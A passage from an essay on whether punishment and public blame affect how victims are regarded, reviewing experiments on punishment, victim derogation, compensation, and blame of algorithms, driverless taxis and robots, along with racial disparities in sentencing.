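Failing to punish an act could also affect victims less directly, by leading people to think the act did little harm. Bregant and colleagues first tested this with invented acts, so that nobody could already have an opinion about them. They asked 270 adults to imagine a planet whose inhabitants sometimes "blick" or "gomp" each other. One group learned only that the aliens generally punish one of these acts and not the other. Of these people, 92 percent thought the punished act was more harmful and 90 percent thought it was morally worse. A second group learned instead that the aliens dislike anyone who does one of the acts, and most of them drew the same conclusions about the disliked act.

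A third group compared an act that the aliens punish but do not hold against anyone with an act that they dislike but do not punish. The group split almost evenly over which was morally worse, but 65 percent thought the punished act was more harmful, while 19 percent thought the disliked one was. In a second experiment, with 125 adults, most of those who faced the same choice judged the punished act more harmful and the disliked act more disgusting. People therefore seem to learn something about harm from punishment that they do not learn from ordinary disapproval.

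The effect was much weaker for acts that exist on Earth. In the third experiment, 161 adults rated two illegal acts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who heard that most places punish people for bringing firewood from another part of the country into a state park gave this an average of 45. Those who heard that most places do not punish it gave it 29. For illegal sports betting the averages were 31 and 28, too close to count as a real difference. The fourth experiment, whose design Bregant and colleagues registered in advance, had 404 participants and four acts. Punished acts scored 36 for harm and unpunished ones 29, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. It was clear for firewood and for carrying a switchblade, doubtful for trespassing, and absent for taking home things that an employer was throwing away. (The published version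 of *Crime Because Punishment?* gives a total of 890 participants for the four experiments, although the samples in the working paper add up to 960.)

Bregant and colleagues expect punishment to have little influence on how people see a killing, because most people already have a firm idea of how harmful killing is. The influence could be greater for injuries people have never come across, such as being locked out of one's home by a software error, because they have less basis for judging the harm.

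The researchers also speculate that people may blame victims when wrongdoers go unpunished. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators let many banks settle without admitting or denying wrongdoing. If people inferred from this that the banks had done less harm than they had thought, they might have blamed borrowers instead for taking out mortgages they could not afford. Similarly, if people heard that the taxi company had paid and that no one was pursuing it, they might blame Joan for crossing the road with a mirror.

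The experiments gave participants no reason for the lack of punishment. Bregant and colleagues note that people may draw very different conclusions depending on whether an act goes unpunished because it is legal, because nobody reported it or because nobody could prove it. Under a no-fault scheme, the reason is that the law does not consider fault. People who understood this should infer little from the lack of a verdict, but it is harder to say whether they would keep it in mind when they heard about a particular death.

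A much larger study counts against the idea that punishment teaches people right from wrong. In *Punishment And Solidarity?* (2017), Pickett and Baker tested a claim, going back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that punishing crime reaffirms the moral beliefs that hold a society together. They gave 5,042 Americans descriptions of crimes in which details varied at random, including whether the offender was caught and punished. They found no support for expressive theories of punishment, because punishment did not change people's moral or social beliefs. It reduced the anger they felt on learning of the crime.

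Pickett and Baker studied beliefs about morality and society, not the victim's standing, so their result is not a failed replication of Bilz. It does suggest that Bregant's aliens are a poor guide to familiar crimes, about which people have already made up their minds. If punishment calms people without changing their beliefs, then without it they might stay angry on Joan's behalf, which would not suggest that they think less of her.

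Two field studies that Bregant and colleagues describe show that even a trivial penalty can change how people understand a duty, though not always as intended. Patricia Funk studied Swiss cantons that had fined people about a dollar or less for not voting. When five cantons repealed their laws, turnout there fell by six to ten percent. Because the fine was too small to frighten anyone, Funk concluded that the law had mattered as a statement that citizens ought to vote. In Israel, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini arranged for some day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. After twelve weeks, the number of late parents had almost doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents had apparently started to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

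Managers and the public might take a levy on taxi companies as a reminder that companies ought not to kill pedestrians, or as the price of killing them. The Israeli fine was under three dollars, and a levy that seriously hurt a company's profits would be harder to treat as a price. But the study of that fine somewhat supports the Wisconsin court's fear, in the Jacques' case, that companies would treat damages as a fee.

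Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) measured social norms among about 5,800 people in Britain and China, asking about actions that become illegal beyond a certain threshold. The results were similarly mixed, with laws often, but not always, influencing what people considered acceptable.

Punishment can also damage the reputation of whoever imposes it. In the five experiments in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), observers who agreed with an act saw its punishers as less legitimate. If most people approved of driverless taxis and thought the company had done its best, they might respect the court less for convicting it without respecting Joan any more.

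### Victims whom nobody can help

The other prediction comes from an experiment reported in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (1966). Lerner and Simmons had 72 female undergraduates watch another student appear to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes in a learning task. The observers described her in unflattering terms when they believed that they would see her suffer again in a second session and that they could do nothing about it.

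Melvin Lerner attributed this to a wish to believe in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens this belief. Observers who can help may restore justice by helping, but those who cannot may persuade themselves that there was no injustice. They look for something the victim did to deserve her suffering and, if they find nothing, may fault her character instead. Lerner (1980) predicted that observers who could not help would reject an innocent victim more strongly the more unjust her fate was. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (2024), which restates the theory, adds that people are more likely to blame or belittle victims whose suffering seems severe, prolonged or uncompensated.

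The word "uncompensated" matters for no-fault schemes because Lerner's theory gives at least as much weight to what happens to the victim as to what happens to the wrongdoer. On Hampton's view, Joan's standing depends on what happens to the wrongdoer. On Lerner's, observers should be tempted to find fault with a victim whose family spends six years in court and loses, and a fund that paid within months would remove some of that temptation. So if Lerner is right, a no-fault scheme could leave victims better regarded than fault-based law does, at least in the many cases where a lawsuit would fail.

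Because Joan died, the fund can relieve her family's hardship but can do nothing for her. Observers may find her death as hard to accept after the payment as before, and they would still have a reason to wonder why she hadn't looked.

People can also help victims while thinking badly of them. In *Justification and compensation*, 136 female undergraduates watched a woman apparently receive painful shocks, under conditions that had led observers in earlier studies to belittle the victim. They could compensate her either before or after rating her personality. Those who had seen her suffer compensated her more than the control group did, whether or not they had belittled her first. Generous payments to victims from a fund would therefore not prove that the public thought well of them.

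Lerner's effect has also appeared inconsistently in recent research. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 results from experiments on the belittling of victims and found a larger effect when the suffering was real and vivid to the observers. But older studies were both more vivid and more likely to report large effects, so vividness might not have been the cause. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two new experiments, in which more vivid suffering did lead people to belittle an innocent victim more. Someone who watched the taxi's own recording of the crash might therefore think worse of Joan, while someone who read two lines about her in a newspaper probably would not.

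Punishment could even make people less willing to help victims. *Observer reactions to victims* (1991), a thesis from Virginia Tech, starts from the idea that people often help victims to restore a sense of fairness, not because the victims need help. Punishing the offender can restore that sense too, so the thesis proposes that people who have seen an offender punished may feel that matters are settled and leave the victim to manage alone. If so, a conviction could leave Joan's family with less help paying their rent.

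### Compensation in place of punishment

When people can choose, many prefer compensation to punishment. *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,010 participants in total. In the first, 150 people each played a game with a partner, actually a computer, who divided a dollar between the two of them. In the most unfair offer, the partner kept 90 cents and left the participant 10. The participant could reverse the split, which gave her more money and punished her partner, or take some compensation and leave her partner's 90 cents alone.

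When the compensation was tiny, most people reversed the split. As it rose, they became less punitive, and once they could have 90 cents without hurting their partner, support for punishment dropped by almost 50 percentage points. In other rounds, they would receive 90 cents whether or not they took money from their partner, and most chose not to take any.

The second experiment makes this look less forgiving. Two hundred people freely set both payments, and on average they left the partner about 50 cents. Heffner and FeldmanHall regard this as minimal punishment, because participants could have taken everything. But when the partner had taken 90 cents, it meant removing about 40 cents, even though participants could have given themselves the full amount without reducing the partner's payment. They may have wanted equality more than revenge. Either way, compensation did not remove their wish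 to reduce what the partner received.

In the third experiment, 134 people imagined being the victim of 29 crimes, from disorderly conduct to murder, and said how much compensation they should receive and how much punishment the offender should get. They wanted more of both for more serious crimes, but the punishment they wanted rose faster, and for the gravest crimes they put punishment ahead of compensation. A compensation fund might therefore satisfy people after a minor injury but leave many dissatisfied after a killing that they saw as a crime.

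The fourth experiment is more encouraging for funds. Two hundred participants chose partners for a game that depended on trust, knowing only how each potential partner had responded to unfair offers, either as the victim or on behalf of someone else. Participants chose partners 45 percent of the time if they had accepted an unfair offer on someone else's behalf, compared with 73 percent if they had accepted one as the victim. The figure rose to 82 percent for partners who had compensated another victim without punishing anyone. Participants disapproved much more of onlookers who did nothing than of those who compensated the victim but declined to punish.

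A fund is an onlooker that compensates, so this result weakens the suspicion that a community seems not to care when it pays without blaming. But the result concerns the reputation of the person who responds, not the victim's. Bilz measured the victim's standing but did not study payments without blame. An experiment could combine the two without much difficulty. Participants could read about a death like Joan's and learn whether the family received money and whether an inquiry found the company at fault. If Hampton is right, a finding of fault should raise Joan's standing whether or not the family is paid. If Lerner is right, the payment should protect her standing even when nobody looks for fault.

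### Making the offender understand

People who want to punish often want something that punishment alone does not give them. Princeton University's news release *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes a series of experiments published that year by the psychologists Friederike Funk and Mario Gollwitzer and the philosopher Victoria McGeer. Students solved anagrams with a partner, who always solved one fewer than they did and then demanded all the money. Most of the students could then reduce the partner's earnings. Some of those who did so heard nothing back. Others received a message in which the partner admitted to being greedy but saw nothing wrong with it, and a third group received one in which the partner admitted that the greed had been wrong.

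Only the last message made punishment satisfying. Silence and defiance left students as dissatisfied as having no chance to punish at all. (The partner was a computer program, so the students were enjoying the repentance of a machine that they took for a person.)

Funk and her colleagues did not test whether repentance would have been enough by itself. Kłusek reports that Hechler and colleagues found in 2021 that it largely is. Victims were satisfied when an offender changed, and punishment added little to their satisfaction. In a 2022 study by Aharoni and colleagues, however, the vast majority of people kept to the sentence they had first recommended, even when told that the offender understood and regretted what he had done, or that he had suffered in jail. Kłusek takes this to support Hampton's theory, on which a sentence that is too short fails to restore the victim's worth however sorry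 the offender is. The result could also mean that people dislike changing their answers.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, measured how much punishment people would give up to explain themselves. They paired participants for the tedious task of adjusting 50 sliders on a screen. One person divided the work, and the other always got at least 40 of the sliders for the same pay. The 805 overworked participants in the final sample could then leave their partner's one-dollar bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents. When the partner would learn nothing about the cut, 20 percent chose the 50-cent cut. When that cut came with a message that the partner had been unfair, 41 percent chose it. The increase came mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen the 90-cent cut. A message that told the partner about the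 loss without giving a reason made no clear difference.

These experiments measure what victims want, not what other people think of them, so they don't contradict Bilz. They suggest that victims can get much of what they want from punishment in a milder form, if the other side has to listen and respond. A fund could require the company to hear from Joan's family and tell them what it has changed.

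Molnar's experiment also shows why the company should have a chance to reply. The people who divided the work had no fair option, because the researchers let them choose only between keeping ten sliders and keeping five. Their partners did not know this, and about two thirds of the partners cut the dividers' bonus. Like Kiener's lorry driver, the people who lost money had a good answer, but nobody asked them for it.

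## Do people blame less when a machine does the harm?

Participants in those experiments judged human wrongdoers, or computer programs they took for people. People may react differently to machines. If they get less angry when a machine does the harm, the public may not blame anyone for it even where the law lets victims sue, and a no-fault scheme would then take less away from those victims. The evidence is mixed. People tend to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, but they often judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver. Researchers ran all the experiments described here in 2023 or earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot or shared a street with a driverless taxi, so the results are evidence of attitudes at that time.

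### Discrimination by algorithm

Amazon developed software to screen job applications, but it marked down CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the software and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes eight studies inspired by this case.

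In the basic version, an audit finds that a software company called AeonTech hires almost no women as engineers because women systematically get lower star ratings than men in the first round of selection. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, others that a self-learning algorithm did. In the second study, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit, meaning that people are less outraged by the same discrimination when an algorithm commits it.

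The effect is fairly reliable but not large. The first 240 people in this study did not show it clearly, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Five replications, which also covered discrimination by race and age, all found it. In the largest, with about 1,500 people in Britain, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was clearer among men than among women, the group discriminated against.

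Bigman and colleagues attribute the deficit to perceived motive. Participants rated how far the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and so on, and the average was 75 for the specialist and 59 for the algorithm. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the difference in outrage disappeared. People were less outraged at the algorithm even though its average rating was above the middle of the scale. In the first study, participants also thought the algorithm was about twice as objective as the specialist and its decisions slightly less discriminatory, although both had treated women the same way.

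Outrage depended heavily on who had built the algorithm. In the sixth study, 783 people in the United States and Canada rated their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.9 for a human specialist and 5.5 for an algorithm of unknown origin. It was 5.8, about the same as for the human, if the algorithm came from a company notorious for treating women badly, and 5.0 if it came from a company that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company. Even so, the result suggests that anger on a victim's behalf depends on what people know about the humans behind the machine. A no-fault fund would not bring such facts to light. A company with a good reputation might also escape much of the anger over discrimination that denied women just as many jobs.

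Describing the algorithm as humanlike did not make people more outraged. In the seventh study, some of the 737 participants read that it formed tastes and opinions like a person on a hiring committee, and others read that it was a mathematical tool. The first group saw more prejudice in it, but both groups rated their outrage at 52 out of 100. The researchers suspect that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which would cancel out the anger from seeing more prejudice.

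The deficit does not seem to come from ignorance about technology either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it was widest in those who claimed to know most about AI and absent in those who claimed to know least. If familiarity has the same effect on the general public, the deficit may have grown since the study. But the employees were about as likely to want the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women whether a machine or a person had done the harm. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but lower outrage may not mean that people demand less for the victims.

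It is less clear whether using an algorithm protects a company. In the third study, people were angrier at AeonTech for letting an algorithm screen applicants, even before they had heard of any discrimination. News of the discrimination then increased their anger less than it did when a human had screened the applicants. By the end, anger at the company was 65 with the algorithm and 60 with the human, too close to count as a real difference. In the fourth study, 211 people judged two companies side by side and were slightly less inclined to blame and punish the one that had used an algorithm. They also gave it less credit if its algorithm had favoured women.

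In the eighth study, 225 participants, all men, read that rejected female applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. They rated their support for holding the company liable at 67 out of 100 if a specialist had done the screening and 49 if an algorithm had. They had just read that the law required proof of intentional prejudice, so anyone who doubted that software can be prejudiced had reason to hesitate. American law also lets applicants challenge, without proving intent, some practices that disadvantage women. The researchers did not ask about such a claim, so the study does not show that people would deny the women a remedy that required no proof of motive.

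Bigman and colleagues do not call the deficit irrational, and on Hieronymi's account of resentment it makes some sense, because the software has no opinion of the women it rejects. But the algorithm's bias usually originates with people. A programmer may have built it in, or the software may have copied the decisions of biased managers. Or women may have left the company because it treated them badly, and the software learned only that women tend to leave. In these cases, the women have a complaint against people whose conduct the algorithm hides. The researchers worry that such discrimination could go "unnoticed and unopposed". People might sympathise with the women and still put less pressure on companies to change.

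Bigman also worked on four studies that found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports that 1,252 participants saw more sexism behind a discriminatory act when an algorithm did it than when a person did. The abstract of this conference poster does not explain the reversal. Participants may have seen the algorithm as carrying out company policy, or they may have heard news stories about biased software, but this is guesswork. The eight earlier studies deserve more weight because the researchers registered nearly all of them in advance and found the deficit in several countries. The poster is still a reason not to treat the deficit as a fixed feature of human psychology.

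### Judges and a driverless taxi

Motive matters less in most road accidents, because a driver who hits a pedestrian rarely means to. A machine's apparent lack of bad intentions therefore makes little difference, and the outrage deficit might not appear.

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 judges, nearly all American, a case much like Joan Pell's. A taxi hits a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building interfered with either the human driver's vision or the sensors of a fully driverless car. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates and that the same company ran both.

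In the first of two studies, the pedestrian was crossing illegally and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school. The judges divided the fault between her and the taxi. On average, they assigned the taxi 52 percent if it was driverless and 43 percent if a human was driving, which left the pedestrian with 48 percent and 57 percent. In the states where these judges sat, a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. Under that rule, 67 percent of the judges would have awarded her some money when the taxi was driverless, compared with 51 percent when a human was driving.

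In the second study, the pedestrian was on a crosswalk and the company accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set damages for her pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi was driverless and $256,000 if a human was driving. A few very high awards pulled up both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case. Twenty-one judges awarded nothing when a human was driving, compared with nine when the taxi was driverless.

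Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against driverless cars, though they concede that the first result may have a reasonable explanation. A human driver can cause an accident through a moment's inattention, while a driverless car's mistake may result from a team of engineers not testing it properly. The effect was also no bigger than some other influences on judges. In Minnesota and Texas, where the researchers gave the human driver a name, judges put 39 percent of the fault on Brad, 43 percent on DeShawn and 47 percent on Bonnie. The driverless car's 52 percent was not reliably higher than Bonnie's share.

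The second result is harder to justify, because the pedestrian's injuries were the same in both versions. Some judges may have imagined a faster and more violent collision. Others may have raised the award to punish the company, as mock jurors sometimes do even when asked only to compensate the victim.

Members of the public seem to react similarly. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe four experiments by Liu and Du in which people blamed automation and its creators more for a crash than they blamed a human driver, and thought the victim should get more compensation. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that people gave more weight to deaths caused by automated vehicles than to those caused by human drivers.

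The pattern changes when a human and a machine share control. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, Awad and colleagues found that when both make errors, people blame the human more than the machine. Copp and colleagues also found that people blamed humans more than machines for a fatal accident. People may think the automated system is the better driver, and so think worse of a human who overrides it or fails to step in.

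This finding matters for test cars with an employee on board, like the one that killed a woman in Arizona. The public may blame the employee, who had a few seconds to react, and pay less attention to the engineers, even though they had months to prevent such a crash. Susienka's warning about "moral crumple zones" applies here. The victim's family would see someone take the blame, but a company could arrange in advance for that person to be its least powerful employee.

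### A war crime by a robot pilot

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested how people react to the kind of case that led Sparrow to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot drops a bomb on surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

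Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot much less responsible than the human pilot, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but on average still rated it above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot than when he had sent the human, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, so the average rating for pilot and general together did not clearly differ between the two versions. The pattern was broadly the same in all three countries.

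According to the paper's abstract, people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but the general's ratings went up. People did hold him less responsible for the robot's crime than they held the human pilot for his own, so nobody in the robot version was blamed as much as the pilot.

Kneer and Christen think their results support Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap. The results show that people still look for someone responsible when a machine kills. But the researchers asked about responsibility, not punishment, so they did not measure how much people wanted the general or the robot to suffer. The results also don't settle whether the general deserved the extra blame. Sparrow would say he did not, if he could neither foresee nor control what the robot did. If Sparrow is right, people responded to the gap by blaming someone who did not deserve it, which was one of Danaher's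 fears.

In these experiments, total blame shrinks mainly in cases of discrimination, where people doubt that the machine meant any harm. After a crash, people blame a fully driverless car and its makers, but they blame the human if there was one at the controls. In the military case, they divide the blame between the robot and the commander who sent it. Joan's death most resembles the judges' case, which suggests that people would blame the taxi company at least as readily as they would blame a human driver. A no-fault scheme for driverless cars would therefore leave people with a good deal of blame and no official way to express it, perhaps more than the existing schemes for ordinary car accidents do.

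### Anger at the machine and regard for the victim

Unlike Bilz, who used ratings of social standing, none of these experiments measured what people thought of the victim. Someone can be furious about a driverless taxi because she distrusts robots, yet care no more about the pedestrian than she otherwise would. And the people who were less outraged by the hiring algorithm may have respected the women it rejected just as much.

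The judges' decisions come closest to showing a difference in regard for the victim. They put less of the fault on a pedestrian if a driverless taxi had hit her, and on average they awarded her more money for her suffering. On Lerner's theory, an unpopular machine could spare her by giving people something else to fault. But the judges had to divide a fixed total of fault, so any extra blame for the taxi meant less for the pedestrian. The higher awards also reflect what the judges thought of the taxi company if they were a disguised punishment. The researchers didn't ask the judges what they thought of the pedestrian, so these results can't show whether they regarded her differently.

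These experiments also stopped at the harm or the judges' verdict and did not compare public responses to the harm. An experiment that varied payment and findings of fault and measured the victim's standing would also have to vary whether a human or a machine did the harm. The results could differ between hiring and driving. If public anger protects a victim's standing, women rejected by an algorithm should have lower standing than women rejected by a manager, even before a court or fund gets involved. A finding of fault would then help the women rejected by an algorithm more than it would help someone like Joan, because the public is already inclined to blame the taxi. If anger at machines is unrelated to regard for their victims, the outrage deficit gives no reason to think that either group needs a public finding more than the other.

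### Punishing the machine

People are willing to hold a machine responsible, which raises the question of whether victims would gain anything from seeing it punished. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, had a small humanoid robot tell people about a decision it had made in a mine. The robot had let a runaway train kill four miners rather than divert it to a track where it would have killed one. One version of the robot reported this flatly, while the other looked down and said it felt guilty and ashamed. In two online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. Another 106 people met it in a Dutch laboratory.

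The title makes the results sound more dramatic than they were. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave the robot an average of 3.1 for how much blame it deserved for the deaths and 2.6 for how much punishment. The Dutch averages were 2.6 and 2.2. Both groups wanted little of either, and slightly less punishment than blame. The title refers to a statistical pattern in the online studies, where people's views about whether the robot could think and feel helped to predict how much punishment they wanted, but not how much blame. The details differed between the two studies, and in the laboratory these views predicted neither. Lee and colleagues did not include a human wrongdoer for comparison, so their studies cannot show whether people judge robots less harshly than humans.

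Another study from 2021, by Lima and colleagues, found more desire for punishment. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), its participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them. Yet most were unwilling to give these systems the independence or assets that the researchers thought an AI would need before anyone could punish it. Participants did not expect punishment to work as retribution or as a deterrent. At most, they thought it might reform the AI, much as corrective feedback improves a program.

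People may still try to punish a machine that treats them unfairly. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They draw on the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from a source other than the apparent cause of their suffering. On this view, someone who is furious with a robot may get little satisfaction from a fine on the company that made it. Ungless and colleagues call for research but present no new data, so their paper does not show how common such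 feelings are. The judges and the participants in the weapons study readily held a company or a general responsible, which suggests that many people can direct their blame at humans.

It is also hard to think of a punishment that would satisfy anyone. Some legal scholars have proposed deleting an AI system in place of the death penalty, or making it work for the public good in place of community service. Ungless and colleagues doubt that people would accept these as punishments, since they may not think deletion harms a program. In Joan's case, a court could order the company to delete the software that killed her, but the company would probably have replaced it already.

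Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot's artificial remorse could be better for victims than silence from humans who admit nothing. A computer program's repentance satisfied the students in Funk's experiments, but they thought the program was a person. Joan's family would know that the taxi was not a person, and if it told them it was ashamed, they might reasonably ask who had written its apology.

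Punishing machines could also help companies to avoid responsibility. Ungless and colleagues cite "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is responsible for. They think Air Canada attempted this after its chatbot misled a customer. The airline lost the case, and the ruling made it as responsible for what the chatbot told customers as for the contents of its website. If courts treated chatbots as offenders in their own right, such attempts might succeed more often. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing an AI could express condemnation, but they think the drawbacks are too great. They would prefer to make a designated person liable for the AI's crimes, which resembles Kiener's proposal that someone should answer to the victims.

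### Blame as protest

In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges defend blaming machines on the grounds that blame can exist without punishment. They accept that blame probably cannot make present-day machines suffer, and they doubt that there is anything good about a wrongdoer's suffering, even a human's. But they argue that blame has other uses, some of which do not require the target to understand it.

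One of these uses is protest. Altehenger and Menges imagine a driverless car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who blame the car stand up for themselves and show others that their safety matters. People also protest when they condemn long-dead slaveholders, who cannot hear them. A second use is to show what the blamer cares about. A bystander who reacts angrily to a machine's racist behaviour shows the victim that someone is on her side. Blame can also start a conversation about what people may expect of such machines, even if the machine takes no part in it.

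This defence brings blame close to what Hampton and Hershovitz want from punishment and damages, because blame mainly serves the victim and the community. The defence also has an answer to the usual complaint that it is unfair to blame those who are not at fault. That complaint matters because blame hurts people, so if blame cannot hurt a machine, blaming it is not unfair. Altehenger and Menges claim only that these benefits give us some reason to blame machines, which other considerations may outweigh.

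But the comparison with slaveholders has a weakness. Slaveholders denied the worth of the people they enslaved, so there was a message for later generations to reject. If a car puts speed ahead of safety, that is because people at the company chose that priority or failed to notice it, and a protest against the car alone doesn't hold them responsible. When the company has been careful, as in Joan's original case, the car has no objectionable priorities. A neighbour who tells Joan's sister that he blames the taxi may comfort her, but he could show the same solidarity by telling her that Joan should still be alive.

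Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming a machine may draw attention away from a guilty designer or company, and reply that in such cases it may be better to blame only the humans. They add that in other cases no human is guilty, and that sometimes the victim needs support before anyone knows who was responsible. Experiments give only limited support to the worry about misdirected blame. In the weapons study, people blamed the robot but still held the general more responsible than when he had sent a human. But Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, which found that people in charge escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person.

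Public blame of AI might help regulators find problems, whether or not the machine deserves it. If residents keep blaming driverless taxis, they may have noticed a danger that the company missed, or they may be unable to find out who is in charge. Either is a good reason to investigate. But the experiments suggest that blame would be an unreliable guide. Judges blamed a driverless taxi more than a human driver for the same accident, while people who read about a biased algorithm were less outraged if it came from a company with a good record on equality. A regulator who relied on public anger would probably hear a lot about taxis and too little about hiring software.

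## Does blame count all victims equally?

Public anger can also depend on who the victim was. If blaming a killer shows that the victim counted, then blaming some killers more than others may show that some victims counted more. American courts provide a good deal of evidence of such differences, both in the sentences they give killers and in the damages they award bereaved families.

### Sentences for killing someone with a car

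In "Sentencing in Homicide Cases and the Role of Vengeance" (2003), the economists Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote used individual American homicide cases to test whether sentences fitted an economic theory in which punishment exists to prevent crime. The sentences partly fitted the theory. Killers who seemed likely to offend again received longer sentences, as did those who committed the kinds of murder that police rarely solve, where a long sentence has to make up for the low chance of arrest. But sentences also varied with the victim's race and sex, which the theory could not easily explain.

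Such differences are hard to interpret in ordinary murders, because killers often choose their victims, and a man who kills his wife may differ from one who kills a rival. Glaeser and Sacerdote therefore examined vehicular homicides separately. A drunk driver does not choose whom he hits, so the victim is close to random and is little evidence of how dangerous the driver is. Yet drivers who killed women received sentences 56 percent longer than drivers who killed men, and drivers who killed black people received sentences 53 percent shorter than drivers whose victims were not black.

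The most obvious explanation is that courts valued some victims more than others, but other explanations are possible because crash victims are not completely random. Many are passengers, often friends or relatives of the driver, and a judge may feel that a man who has killed his brother has suffered enough. Pedestrians tend to die near their homes, so racial differences in sentences may partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods and the courts that heard the cases. Sentencing data also exclude drivers who were never prosecuted. If prosecutors pursued only the worst drivers when the victim was black, the true gap would be wider than the gap in sentences.

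The longer sentences for killing women are a further reason for caution. Women have rarely had higher social standing than men, so it would be odd to conclude that the courts valued their lives more. Judges may have seen women as more vulnerable, or found it easier to imagine them as blameless. The shorter sentences for killing black people fit a long history of contempt for them and are much harder to explain innocently.

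### Death sentences in Georgia

The best-known evidence comes from death sentences. In 1978 a court in Georgia convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during the robbery of a furniture store, and sentenced him to death. He challenged the sentence with a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) sets out the figures:

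| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Court imposed death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Overall, 11 percent of defendants charged with killing white people received a death sentence, compared with 1 percent of those charged with killing black people. White defendants received death sentences more often than black defendants, 7 percent against 4 percent. This is possible because, among both white and black defendants, those charged with killing white people were much more likely to be sentenced to death.

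These raw figures could reflect differences between the murders. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper is more likely to be sentenced to death than a man who kills a friend in a quarrel. Baldus and his colleagues therefore collected 230 facts about each case, other than race, that might explain the gap. In a model that accounted for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The defendant's race made little difference.

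The victim's race mattered most when the right sentence was in doubt. Baldus testified that the effect disappeared in the most brutal cases because everyone agreed on death. In the middle range, which he thought included McCleskey's case, 34 percent of the killers of white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14 percent of the killers of black victims. Justice William Brennan wrote that of every 34 defendants like McCleskey who were sentenced to death for killing a white person, 20 would not have been if the victim had been black.

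The federal trial court rejected the study. It fairly pointed out that the researchers often didn't know whether a prosecutor had offered a plea bargain, and that adding 20 more variables to the largest model made the effect of race much less statistically certain. The court also complained that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases, but it had misread a statistic that measures how much of the variation in sentences a model accounts for, not how many cases it predicts correctly.

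The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had meant to discriminate. Powell reasoned that statistics about hundreds of different juries could show only a risk of this. He also considered discretion essential to criminal justice because it allowed mercy. "We decline to assume that what is unexplained is invidious," he wrote. He worried that defendants might use similar statistics to challenge other punishments or the effect of a victim's looks, and he thought legislatures should consider such arguments.

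Brennan called this "a fear of too much justice". He argued that being less willing to impose the death penalty when the victim is black "reflects a devaluation of the lives of black persons". Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991, and Powell later regretted his vote, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp*.

The majority found only that McCleskey had not proved what the Constitution required him to prove, not that Georgia valued all victims equally. Brennan's interpretation therefore remains open. It is plausible but does not follow from the numbers alone. For example, residents of a mostly black district might oppose the death penalty and refuse to impose it even on people who had killed neighbours they loved. A light sentence would not then mean that they thought little of the victim. This explanation fits the prosecutors' decisions less well, because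 they sought death nearly five times as often when a black defendant's victim was white as when the victim was black.

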